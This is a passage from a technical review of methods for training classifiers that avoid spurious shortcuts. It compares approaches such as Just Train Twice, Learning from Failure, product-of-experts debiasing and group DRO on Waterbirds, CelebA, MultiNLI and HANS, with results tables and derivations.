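| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 (97.3) | 78.0 (91.2) | 86.7 (93.3) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.2 (95.6) | 77.2 (85.1) | 81.1 (88.0) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 (82.4) | 70.2 (80.8) | 72.6 (78.6) | 77.7 (81.4) |
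| CivilComments | 57.4 (92.6) | 58.8 (92.5) | 69.3 (91.1) | 69.9 (88.9) |

Just Train Twice is simpler than Learning from Failure but has higher worst-group accuracy on every dataset. On average, it raises worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points over ordinary training, closing 75% of the gap to group DRO. The share closed ranges from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments.

The CivilComments result is the least informative about counterexamples, although it looks the best. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two classes gives about the same worst-group accuracy there as group DRO. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage because it can't handle the dataset's 16 overlapping groups, so they trained it on four broader ones, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity.

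For the other three datasets, they took the group DRO results from Sagawa and colleagues instead of running group DRO themselves. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice scores only about a point higher than Idrissi and colleagues' carefully tuned ordinary training. The 34-point gain on CelebA is much harder to attribute to tuning.

The method lowers average accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ordinary training, and by 7.6 points on CelebA. Some drop is expected, since the shortcut helps on most test examples when the test data resembles the training data. But group DRO loses only 2.7 points on CelebA while doing better on the worst group, so at least part of the drop seems to come from emphasising the wrong examples.

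### Choosing the examples once or repeatedly

Liu and colleagues also compared their method with an older approach that needs no group labels during training. *CVaR DRO* minimises a quantity called the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest loss. For $n$ training examples with losses $\ell_i$, the objective is

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i=1,\quad 0\le w_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

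The maximum puts the largest permitted weight on the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest loss and no weight on the rest. If we set $\alpha$ to 56/4,795, the share of the smallest group in Waterbirds, the objective is the average loss over the 56 images with the highest loss. Every group has at least 56 images, so no group's average loss can exceed this average. Lowering the objective therefore lowers an upper bound on the average loss of every group, whatever the groups are.

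This guarantee covers far more than an engineer usually needs. The 56 images with the highest loss can come from all four groups, and their losses may be high for reasons unrelated to the background. Liu and colleagues suggest that this makes the objective too conservative. CVaR DRO improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training by 3.3 points on Waterbirds, 17.2 on CelebA, 0.1 on MultiNLI and 3.1 on CivilComments. Just Train Twice improved it by far more on all four datasets.

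Both methods emphasise examples with high loss, but their results differ greatly. On CelebA, this is partly because they select different numbers of examples. At the best value of $\alpha$, 0.85%, the selected examples included only 13% of the blond men, while the error set of Just Train Twice included nearly 95% of them.

CVaR DRO also reselects its examples at every step, using the current model's losses, whereas Just Train Twice selects them once. To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues modified Just Train Twice on Waterbirds. They trained the biased model for 50 epochs as before, but then recomputed the error set at regular intervals from the final model's mistakes, and retuned the other settings for each interval.

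| Error set recomputed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 epochs | 89.2 | 77.1 |
| Every 20 epochs | 86.3 | 72.1 |
| Every 30 epochs | 91.4 | 86.8 |
| Every 50 epochs | 93.1 | 88.6 |
| Never (the standard method) | 93.3 | 86.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping the error set fixed appears to be critical, at least on Waterbirds, though their results support a weaker claim. Recomputing the set frequently lowers accuracy by 10 to 15 points, but recomputing it every 30 or 50 epochs does no harm, and the highest worst-group accuracy in the table comes from a set that changes. The order of the first two rows also suggests that the results are fairly noisy.

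A likely reason is that the final model's mistakes stop being informative once it has trained on the upweighted examples. It sees the waterbirds on land 100 times per epoch, so it learns to classify them correctly and they drop out of the error set. Its remaining mistakes may well be on ordinary pictures, which had less weight in training. The next error set emphasises those, and the model can go back to relying on the background. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in CVaR DRO on Waterbirds, which alternated between emphasising the worst group and emphasising the others. At some points the selection included as few as 20% of the worst group's images. They leave the full explanation to future work.

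Boosting also selects new examples in every round, but this problem affects it less because the earlier classifiers stay in the vote, so what they learned isn't lost. Learning from Failure also changes its example weights at every step, but its biased model never trains with them, so the signal that marks the counterexamples doesn't disappear as the final model improves. However, Liu and colleagues say that alternating updates between two models tends to make training unstable.

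### Filtering the biased model's training data

If the biased model's failures identify the counterexamples, one way to improve the method is to make that model more biased. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, argue that earlier work had concentrated on the final model and neglected the biased one. On data with 1% counterexamples, they trained one biased model with the generalised cross-entropy and another with explicit labels for the shortcut. The first did better on a balanced test set because it had learned some of the core feature from the few counterexamples in its training data. As a result, its weights separated counterexamples from aligned examples less clearly, and the final model was less accurate.

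They then removed known counterexamples from the biased model's training data and left the final model's data unchanged. In this experiment, they trained the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy. Besides Colored MNIST, they used two photograph datasets, BFFHQ and Dogs & Cats. The classifier labels faces in BFFHQ as young or old, with gender as the shortcut. In Dogs & Cats, the shortcut is the animal's colour. The table gives the final model's accuracy on balanced test sets.

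| Aligned examples kept | Counterexamples kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5 | 62.1 | 53.1 |
| 100% | 60% | 73.9 | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| 60% | 20% | 75.8 | 75.9 | 63.9 |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2 | 69.1 | 60.8 |

Removing four fifths of the counterexamples from the biased model's data raises the final model's accuracy by 17 to 26 points. These counterexamples made up less than 1% of the data. The result also helps interpret Nam and colleagues' ablation. The ordinary loss is good enough for the biased model if its training data contains few counterexamples, so the special loss is one way to keep the model biased but isn't essential to the method. The last two rows show that the biased model also needs plenty of aligned examples to learn the shortcut well.

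An engineer without group labels can't remove the counterexamples directly. Lee and colleagues' method, BiasEnsemble, tries to find them with five networks. These start from different random weights and train with generalised cross-entropy for 1,000 steps, a fiftieth of the full training time. An example stays in the biased model's data only if at least three of the five networks assign a probability of 0.99 or more to its correct label. The biased model then trains on the remaining examples, and the final model trains on all the data, with each example weighted as in Learning from Failure.

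The method uses five networks because a shortcut such as gender consists of several visual cues. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced each network showed that one relied mainly on the lips and another on the hairstyle. A single network may therefore miss a counterexample that a vote among five would catch. On Dogs & Cats, accuracy was 77.0% with one network and 81.5% with five, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 6.6 points to 1.1.

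The next table shows the results with 1% counterexamples, along with the share of aligned examples and counterexamples that remained after filtering.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | With filtering | Aligned kept | Counterexamples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.1 | 76.8 | 81.2 | 99.96% | 1.4% |
| BFFHQ | 61.0 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 92.2% | 24.4% |
| Dogs & Cats | 48.1 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 88.6% | 9.5% |
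| BAR | 70.6 | 70.2 | 73.4 | 98.4% | 51.4% |

The filter works almost perfectly on Colored MNIST and much less well on photographs. On BAR, it misses half of the counterexamples. Learning from Failure on its own also does no better than ordinary training there, even though this version of BAR, unlike the original, contains some known counterexamples. Nam and colleagues had reported an 11-point gain on the original. All of these accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because Lee and colleagues report each run's best test accuracy during training.

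Filtering still requires the shortcut to be easier to learn than the core feature. The five networks find counterexamples by getting them wrong early in training, so the method relies on this assumption twice, once to clean the biased model's data and again to weight the final model's. If the early mistakes have another cause, the filter will remove the wrong examples.

### Weighting by degree and keeping the first model

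An error set doesn't distinguish near misses from confident mistakes. Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, instead sample each training example in proportion to $1-p_B$, where $p_B$ is the probability that the biased model assigns to the correct label. An example with $p_B=0.05$ is then sampled 19 times as often as one with $p_B=0.95$.

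They derive this rule from an objective that resembles group DRO but has only two groups, the aligned examples and the counterexamples. The objective is to minimise the larger of the two groups' average losses. As long as the counterexamples have the higher loss, this is the same as minimising their average loss alone, so the ideal weight for an aligned example is zero. They use $1-p_B$ in place of the unknown probability that an example is a counterexample.

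The derivation holds only while the final model does worse on counterexamples than on aligned examples. Han and colleagues satisfy this condition at the start of training by starting the final model as a copy of the biased model. The sampling probabilities then stay fixed, so the algorithm no longer follows the objective exactly if the final model becomes better on counterexamples.

On a version of Colored MNIST with 0.5% counterexamples, this copying alone raised accuracy from 66.1% to 89.1%. Training the biased model with generalised cross-entropy instead of an ordinary loss raised it to 95.9%, and adding data augmentation, which randomly alters the colours and angles of the training images, raised it to 97.5%. With a newly initialised final model, the same two changes together raised accuracy only from 66.1% to 66.5%. How much the generalised cross-entropy helps therefore depends on the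 rest of the algorithm.

Just Train Twice did worse in Han and colleagues' comparison than in Liu and colleagues' own results. On the counterexamples in BFFHQ's test set, ordinary training scored 55.9%, Just Train Twice 56.1%, and Han and colleagues' method 76.8%. On BAR, Just Train Twice again gained less than a point over ordinary training. Han and colleagues' BFFHQ result depended heavily on augmentation, though. Without it, their method scored 63.4%, below two competing methods that reached about 70%. The CelebA comparison is cleaner because Han and colleagues used no extra augmentation there. Their method's worst-group accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 81.5% for Just Train Twice, and its average accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 88.1%.

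### Ranking examples when there are several shortcuts

The methods so far divide or weight the training data according to one biased model. This can fail if the data has several shortcuts, because a model that relies on the easiest one may not reveal the others. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) proposes uncovering the shortcuts one after another and ranking the training examples by how strongly each example contains them.

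Their example is a dataset in which most cows stand on grass in daylight and most camels stand in the desert at night. A network first learns to separate the animals by background. If we remove the examples it has learned this way, the background no longer helps, and the network learns to use the lighting instead. It has to learn what cows and camels look like only after we also remove the examples it can classify by lighting. The order in which the network learns the examples gives the ranking, from those with the most shortcuts to those with the fewest.

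Sebra, short for self-guided bias ranking, carries this out during a single training run. In each epoch, it does the following:

1. It selects the examples that the network hasn't yet learned sufficiently well.
2. It trains on them with extra weight on the easier ones.
3. It moves the examples that the network has now learned to the ranked list and excludes them from further training.

Any examples left at the end go to the bottom of the list. Examples learned in the same epoch are ordered by their weights.

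The second step may seem backwards, since the aim is to find hard examples. But it serves the same purpose as the generalised cross-entropy, and the mathematics is nearly the same. For an example still in training, Sebra chooses the weight $u$ that minimises

$$u\,\mathrm{CE}+\beta\,(u\ln u-u),$$

where $\beta$ is a setting. The second term prevents the trivial solution of setting every weight to zero. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $\mathrm{CE}+\beta\ln u=0$, and therefore

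$$u=e^{-\mathrm{CE}/\beta}=p^{1/\beta}.$$

This is the same factor that multiplies the gradient in Nam and colleagues' loss, with $q=1/\beta$. Unlike Learning from Failure, Sebra removes examples once the model has learned them. In Learning from Failure, the aligned examples dominate the biased model's training throughout, so nothing pushes it to learn a second shortcut.

Kappiyath and colleagues use the ranking to train the final model by *contrastive learning* rather than upweighting. Contrastive learning adjusts a network's internal representations of pairs of examples. Here, it pulls the representation of an example towards those of examples further down the ranking, which carry fewer shortcuts, and pushes it away from those of examples with the same rank. A cow on sunlit grass and a cow in the desert at night share little besides the cow, so bringing their representations together should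 favour the core feature.

They report average improvements of 10% on UrbanCars and CelebA and 6% on BAR over the best earlier methods that don't use shortcut labels. These gains come from the ranking and the contrastive training together, so we can't tell from them how much better the ranking is than a simple error set.

The ranking assumes that the harder an example is to learn, the fewer shortcuts it contains, which Kappiyath and colleagues call the "Hardness-Spuriosity Symmetry." They define the amount of shortcut in an example as the fraction of the dataset's shortcut features that it contains. Taken literally, this definition gives a camel and a cow on sunlit grass the same score, since both pictures contain the same grass and daylight. Yet the camel is a counterexample to both shortcuts, so it will be very hard for a network that has learned them. For the assumption to hold, a shortcut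 must count only when it points to the example's own class. Even then, the ranking doesn't separate a camel that is hard because of misleading cues from one that is hard because it is barely visible.

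## Discounting what a weak model already predicts in language tasks

Language researchers were already using a biased model to correct a second one in 2019, a year before Learning from Failure. They started from the finding that a model that sees only one of the two sentences in a sentence-pair task can often guess the label.

Each MultiNLI example has two sentences, a *premise* followed by a *hypothesis*, and is labeled *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, trained a network on the hypotheses alone. It classified 52.5% of them correctly, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

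Negation words predict the contradiction label because of how the data was written. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and the quickest way to write a contradiction is to negate the premise. Models can also use word overlap as a shortcut, because hypotheses that share many words with their premise tend to follow from it. A model that relies on overlap will predict that "The man hit a dog" entails "The dog hit the man."

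### Three ways to build the biased model

If the engineer knows the shortcut, she can restrict the biased model's input so that it can learn little else. One example is the hypothesis-only network used by He and colleagues. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, did the same for questions about pictures, where their biased model received the type of question ("What color is...") but not the picture. Word overlap depends on both sentences, so for that shortcut they gave a linear classifier a few measures of overlap. This approach doesn't depend on networks learning shortcuts first, but it only works for shortcuts that someone has already identified.

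Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, removed that requirement by using a small network as the biased model. Their final model was BERT, a pretrained language network with 110 million parameters, and the small network was a version with 4 million. The small network scored 67% on MultiNLI, compared with 84% for BERT. They also tested the small network on HANS, a challenge set of 30,000 pairs designed to defeat the overlap shortcut. The two sentences in each pair share their words, but the hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of the pairs. The small network classified 99.8% of the entailment pairs correctly but only 0.4% of the others, so it was relying almost entirely on overlap.

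Sanh and colleagues then examined 1,000 MultiNLI training examples that the small network got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation word. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. Most of these mistakes therefore look like counterexamples to one of the two known shortcuts. The second figure is harder to interpret because Sanh and colleagues don't report how common such overlap is in the whole dataset.

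Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, kept the network at full size and limited its training data. Their biased model for MultiNLI was a copy of BERT trained for three epochs on 2,000 examples. To check that such a model learns shortcuts, they marked some of the hypotheses with a digit that usually indicated the label. The model classified 98% of test pairs correctly when the digit matched the label and 8% when it didn't. A model trained for one epoch on 5,000 examples relied on the digit just as heavily, but its predictions had low confidence, so its probabilities would have been less useful for deciding which examples to discount.

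They chose the number of examples and epochs so that the biased model would classify 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples correctly and make more than 90% of its predictions with confidence above 0.9. Neither criterion requires group labels, whereas tuning Just Train Twice does.

### The product of experts

All four papers use the biased model in a *product of experts*, which multiplies the probabilities of two models. For each class $k$, let $p_{B,k}$ be the biased model's probability and $p_{D,k}$ the final model's. The combined prediction is

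$$\log \hat p_k=\log p_{B,k}+\log p_{D,k}-\log\sum_j p_{B,j}\,p_{D,j},$$

where the last term makes the probabilities sum to one. Training minimises $-\log\hat p_y$ for the correct label $y$, but it updates only the final model and leaves the biased one fixed. In use, the final model makes its predictions alone. Fazla and Hashemi's second network, which they use to score images, trains in the same way.

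Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Suppose an example consists of a shortcut part $s$ and a remainder $r$, and that the two are independent once we know the label. Then

$$p(y\mid s,r)\ \propto\ p(y\mid r)\,p(s\mid y)\ \propto\ p(y\mid r)\,\frac{p(y\mid s)}{p(y)}.$$

If the classes are equally common, $p(y)$ is constant and can be dropped. The biased model outputs $p(y\mid s)$, so the combined prediction is correct when the final model outputs $p(y\mid r)$, the prediction from everything except the shortcut.

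With two classes, the effect on training is easy to calculate. Let $p_B$ and $p_D$ be the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct label. The combined probability is

$$\hat p=\frac{p_Bp_D}{p_Bp_D+(1-p_B)(1-p_D)}.$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the final model's log-odds has size $1-\hat p$, compared with $1-p_D$ in ordinary training. The table also includes *reweighting*, a simpler method that multiplies each example's ordinary loss by $1-p_B$. Clark and colleagues used reweighting as a baseline, and Han and colleagues later sampled examples according to $1-p_B$.

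| Biased model, $p_B$ | Final model, $p_D$ | Ordinary gradient | Product of experts | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (confidently right) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.50 (undecided) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 (confidently wrong) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| 0.95 (confidently right) | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 (undecided) | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 (confidently wrong) | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.095 |

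When the biased model is confidently right, the gradient nearly vanishes, so the final model learns almost nothing from the example. When the biased model is uncertain, training proceeds as usual. When it is confidently wrong, the gradient is larger than in ordinary training and stays large even after the final model has learned the right answer. In that case, the final model has to assign the correct label a probability of 0.997 to bring the label's combined probability up to 0.95.

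Under both reweighting and the product of experts, the example that the weak model gets confidently wrong at first counts 19 times as much as the one it gets confidently right. Once the final model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on both examples, the ratio is still 19 under reweighting but exceeds 100 under the product of experts.

Reweighting and the product of experts also differ when a shortcut rules out an answer without picking one. Clark and colleagues added a code to MultiNLI that named the correct label only 3% of the time, so it nearly always ruled out one of the three classes. The biased model then gave the correct label a probability of about one half on almost every example, which made the weights nearly uniform. On test data where the code was random, reweighting scored 70.4%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training. The product of experts reached 77.3%, close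 to the 78.9% from training with random codes, because it uses the biased model's probabilities for all three classes. Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting needs at least a few "bias-free examples", apparently meaning examples where the shortcut helps little.

The product of experts also has a weakness when the independence assumption fails. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues added a second marker that showed whether the code was reliable. When the code was marked as random, the final model learned to cancel out the biased model's prediction. It gave the class named by the code an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it a third. Letting the final model adjust the weight of the biased model's prediction on each example raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%. On some other tasks, however, the final model learned to ignore the biased model.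 Clark and colleagues added a penalty to prevent this, but they tuned its strength on the test set, so the results with the penalty are optimistic.

### Training again on forgotten examples

A simpler method, which needs no combined prediction or weights, is to train the model further on the hard examples alone. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, call a training example *forgettable* if a model classifies it correctly at one point in training and wrongly later, or never classifies it correctly. To find these examples, they trained a simple model for five epochs and recorded its mistakes after each one. Using a model that averages the words of each sentence and ignores their order, they found 63,390 forgettable examples, about 16% of MultiNLI's training set. They then trained BERT for three epochs on all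 the data and for three more, at a lower learning rate, on only the forgettable examples.

The forgettable examples do seem to counter the negation shortcut. In the full training set, 31.5% of contradictions contain a word such as "not" or "never", compared with 10.4% of other pairs. Among the forgettable examples, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%, so these words no longer predict a contradiction. Both groups still include pairs with and without such words, though, so the forgettable set is closer to balanced than to consisting only of counterexamples.

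### Results on the challenge sets

The next table gives accuracy in per cent before and after each method, with BERT as the final model. Each HANS score for Sanh and colleagues is the average of their results on the dataset's two halves.

| Paper | Biased model | Method | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | overlap features | product of experts | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
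| Clark and colleagues | overlap features | reweighting | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 |
| Sanh and colleagues | small network | product of experts | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 |
| Utama and colleagues | few examples | product of experts | 84.5 → 80.7 | 61.5 → 68.5 |
| Utama and colleagues | few examples | reweighting | 84.5 → 81.4 | 61.5 → 68.6 |
| Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | word averages | forgettable examples | 84.4 → 83.1 | 62.9 → 70.5 |

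The gains on HANS are similar, between 5 and 8 points, and reweighting does at least as well as the product of experts. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, so even the best result leaves a lot of room for improvement. As a control, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues ran the second round of training on the same number of random examples. This raised the HANS score by less than a point, so the choice of examples accounts for most of the gain. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by about five points, but those groups concern negation rather than overlap.

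Sanh and colleagues report that accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, while accuracy on the entailment half fell from 98.1% to 81.1%. Part of the change could be that the model answered "entailment" less often. Doing so at random would lower accuracy on one half as much as it raised accuracy on the other, so the gain of about 6 points in average accuracy is the better measure of improvement. The results also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points on the two halves.

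The methods lower accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI data by between 0.7 and 3.8 points. He and colleagues expect a drop because the final model is no longer optimised for data that resembles the training set, and because it learns little from the examples that the biased model already predicts. Adding back some of the ordinary training loss recovers part of the lost accuracy. In Sanh and colleagues' experiments, this raised MultiNLI accuracy from 81.4% to 83.3% and lowered the average HANS score by less than a point.

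Utama and colleagues instead made the biased model's probabilities more even as training went on, which gradually restored the influence of the discounted examples. A small adjustment raised their product-of-experts model's MultiNLI accuracy from 80.7% to 81.9% but lowered its HANS score from 68.5% to 66.8%. On a paraphrase task, they continued the adjustment until every example counted equally. Performance on the challenge set fell back to the level of ordinary training, so the final model had evidently learned the shortcut.

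The biased model also has to be weak enough. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the final model correctly classified 97% of HANS's non-entailment pairs, but only 3% of its entailment pairs and 28% of MultiNLI examples. It had largely learned not to predict "entailment" when the words overlapped. A strong biased model predicts most examples well, including many that require some understanding, so the final model has little left to learn except to make different predictions.

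FEVER is a fact-checking dataset for training classifiers to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or doesn't settle it. Phrases such as "did not" in a claim predict that the evidence refutes it, so a model can often guess the label from the claim alone. A symmetric version of the test set balances these phrases across the labels. Sanh and colleagues' product of experts raised accuracy on the symmetric set from 55.1% to 60.0%, but lowered it on ordinary FEVER data by 3.6 points. Utama and colleagues' version raised symmetric accuracy from 63.1% to 65.3% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 points. Their baselines differ by 8 points, so we can't compare the final scores. Sanh and colleagues also cite an earlier product of experts with a claim-only biased model, which gained nearly 10 points over its own baseline. When the engineer knows the shortcut, a biased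 model built for it may work better than a small network.

More recent results suggest that the choice of final model matters at least as much. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a large language model propose shortcuts by writing short programs that test for a feature, such as a negation word. They built a biased model from the features that passed statistical tests. On HANS, a product of experts with additional group weights raised BERT's score by 12.6 points to 65.0%. That gain is larger than in the earlier papers mainly because BERT scored only about 52% here with ordinary training. RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT with stronger pretraining, scored 74.5% with ordinary training, which is higher than any of the debiased BERT models above. The product of experts raised RoBERTa's score by 4 points.

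On CivilComments, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 59.0% with ordinary training and 66.0% with a product of experts. Retraining only the last layer on groups defined by the same programs gave 71.8%, so a product of experts isn't always the best way to use a known shortcut.

### Whether the final model uses the same words

Discounting an example makes sense if the final model would otherwise solve it by the same shortcut as the biased model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this on MultiNLI and FEVER. They compared an ordinarily trained BERT with two biased models, one that saw only the hypothesis or claim and another that used Sanh and colleagues' small network. They looked at the "easy" validation examples, which both BERT and the biased model classify correctly.

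To measure how much each word matters to a model, they deleted it and recorded how far the model's score for the correct label fell:

$$e_f(x_j)=f(x)_y-f(x\setminus x_j)_y.$$

Here $f(x)_y$ is model $f$'s score for the correct label $y$, before conversion to a probability, and $x\setminus x_j$ is the input without word $j$, or without one piece of a word if BERT splits it. Deleting each word or piece in turn gives a list of numbers for each model, and the cosine similarity between the lists measures how similar the two models are in which words matter to them.

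Two people then used the deletion scores to judge by hand whether the two models had relied on similar evidence in 1,000 examples, 250 for each combination of dataset and biased model. If we pick one example they judged similar and one they judged different, the cosine similarity is higher for the similar one 93% to 97% of the time. The cosine similarity therefore summarizes the deletion scores well. But because the judges worked from the same scores, this check can't show that deleting single words reveals everything a model uses.

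Using a threshold based on these judgements, Amirkhani and Pilehvar found that BERT used different evidence from the biased model in about a third of the easy examples. With the small network on FEVER, the share was close to half. In one MultiNLI example, the biased model relied mostly on the word "never" in the hypothesis, while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked". They conclude that discounting such examples wastes training data, because the final model wasn't using the biased model's shortcut on them. By their figures, though, the assumption still holds for most easy examples.

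Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether classifiers rely on ten features that predict a label in MultiNLI. They had a language model edit each feature out of examples without changing the relation between the sentences, then checked whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the features and RoBERTa on six. One feature, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, made the odds of its associated label ten times as high, yet neither classifier relied on it. A biased model could learn such a feature and discount examples for a shortcut that the final model doesn't use.

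The same caution applies to *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, and found that length and formatting predicted rejection in one part of it. They didn't test a reward model, so the result shows only that the data contains the shortcut.

However, Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out that the different evidence the final model uses may be another shortcut. If so, restoring full weight to these examples would strengthen that shortcut. Amirkhani and Pilehvar didn't retrain a model this way, so they have no direct measure of how much useful training signal the usual methods lose.

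Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, show how one shortcut can replace another. They built datasets with two shortcuts and gave the biased model only one of them. In one task, the classifier has to tell synonyms from antonyms within a sentence. They measured how often its predictions followed each shortcut, where 50% means no reliance. With a product of experts, reliance on the targeted shortcut fell from 90% to 50%, but reliance on the one withheld from the biased model rose from 75% to 100%. Reweighting had nearly the same effect. Accuracy on examples with neither shortcut barely changed, going from 67.6% to 70.1% with the product of experts and to 67.1% with reweighting. A test for the targeted shortcut alone would have suggested complete success. However, these datasets are small and artificial, and the switch was much weaker on the easiest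 task.

A biased model that captures several shortcuts may reduce this risk. Utama and colleagues trained final models on MultiNLI and tested them on four other datasets for the same task. With a biased model built only for word overlap, accuracy rose on two datasets and fell slightly on the other two. With their few-example model, it rose on all four, by 1.1 points on average. But capturing more shortcuts also means discounting more of the training data, which increases the waste that Amirkhani and Pilehvar describe.

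## Does the training data contain enough counterexamples?

Retraining on hard examples can give one picture of a waterbird on land a hundred times the weight, but it can't add a second picture. Nam and colleagues assume that the data contains counterexamples, which they say "indeed is the case in real-life application scenarios". They offer no evidence for this, and they designed the training set of their own BAR dataset to contain none. A large dataset may well include a few exceptions to any shortcut, but a few may not be enough to teach a network the core feature.

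### As counterexamples become rarer

Nam and colleagues varied the share of aligned images in their artificial datasets. For each share, the table shows the approximate number of counterexamples left and the accuracy, in per cent, on the balanced evaluation sets.

| Dataset | Aligned | Counterexamples | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 3,000 | 77.63 | 85.39 | 84.50 |
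| Colored MNIST | 98% | 1,200 | 62.29 | 80.48 | 76.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 99% | 600 | 50.34 | 74.01 | 71.33 |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 300 | 35.34 | 63.39 | 59.67 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 95% | 2,500 | 45.24 | 59.95 | 53.15 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 98% | 1,000 | 30.21 | 49.43 | 40.19 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 99% | 500 | 22.72 | 41.37 | 32.11 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 99.5% | 250 | 17.93 | 31.66 | 29.26 |

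On Colored MNIST, cutting the counterexamples from 3,000 to 300 lowers accuracy by 22 points for Learning from Failure and by 42 points for ordinary training, so Learning from Failure's advantage grows from 8 points to 28. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the objects are harder to recognise than digits, the advantage is largest, at 19 points, when 98% of the training examples are aligned with the bias, and it shrinks to 14 points at 99.5%. The advantage rises and falls similarly on the second version of that dataset.

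Group DRO receives the group labels, so it doesn't have to infer which examples are counterexamples, yet its column shows a 25-point loss on Colored MNIST. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from the scarcity of counterexamples. With 300 of them, each digit appears in the wrong colour about 30 times, spread over nine colours, which leaves about three images for each combination. A higher weight increases the influence of those three images, but the network still trains on only three people's handwriting for that combination.

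These experiments change the number of counterexamples and their share of the data together. A researcher could separate their effects by shrinking the whole dataset while keeping the share constant. The distinction matters because upweighting can correct for a small share of counterexamples but not for a small number of them.

### When the shortcut fits every training example

Suppose that a classifier $f_s$ uses only the shortcut and has zero loss on every training example. Then for any weights $w_i\ge 0$,

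$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f_s;x_i,y_i)=0.$$

If the training data contains no counterexamples, no classifier can have a lower weighted loss than one that uses only the background, so no choice of weights makes the bird a better basis for classification. Group labels don't help either, because the groups that would contain the counterexamples are empty.

If the training data contains no counterexamples, a biased model that has fully learned the shortcut makes no mistakes on it. In Just Train Twice, the error set is then empty, and the second round of training is the same as ordinary training. In Learning from Failure, the biased model comes to fit every image, so any differences between the images' weights reflect something other than whether the shortcut fails, such as how clearly the background is visible.

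Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested this case by removing the counterexamples from the training sets of several benchmarks and leaving the test data unchanged. The table gives their results for two of these, in per cent. DivDis is their own method, which also uses unlabelled images and a few extra labels.

| Method | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | MultiNLI: average | MultiNLI: worst group |
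|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Ordinary training | 60.5 | 7.0 | 53.2 | 22.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 44.6 | 26.5 | 80.0 | 40.5 |
| Group DRO | 55.6 | 47.1 | 79.1 | 39.8 |
| DivDis | 87.6 | 82.4 | 79.9 | 71.5 |

On Waterbirds, neither Just Train Twice nor group DRO does better than guessing on the worst group. The argument above predicts that Just Train Twice would match ordinary training exactly, but it doesn't, probably because its biased model stops training early and still misclassifies some aligned images, so the error set isn't empty. Those images may come disproportionately from the rarer class, the waterbirds. Each remaining group is a whole class, so group DRO can only balance the two classes here, but even that raises worst-group accuracy from 7% to 47%.

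The Waterbirds figures for Just Train Twice may also be unreliable. The paper's appendix gives the same two figures, 44.6% and 26.5%, for a CelebA task, but another of its tables gives 71.4% and 51.2% for that task, so at least one of these entries must be wrong.

### Training classifiers that disagree

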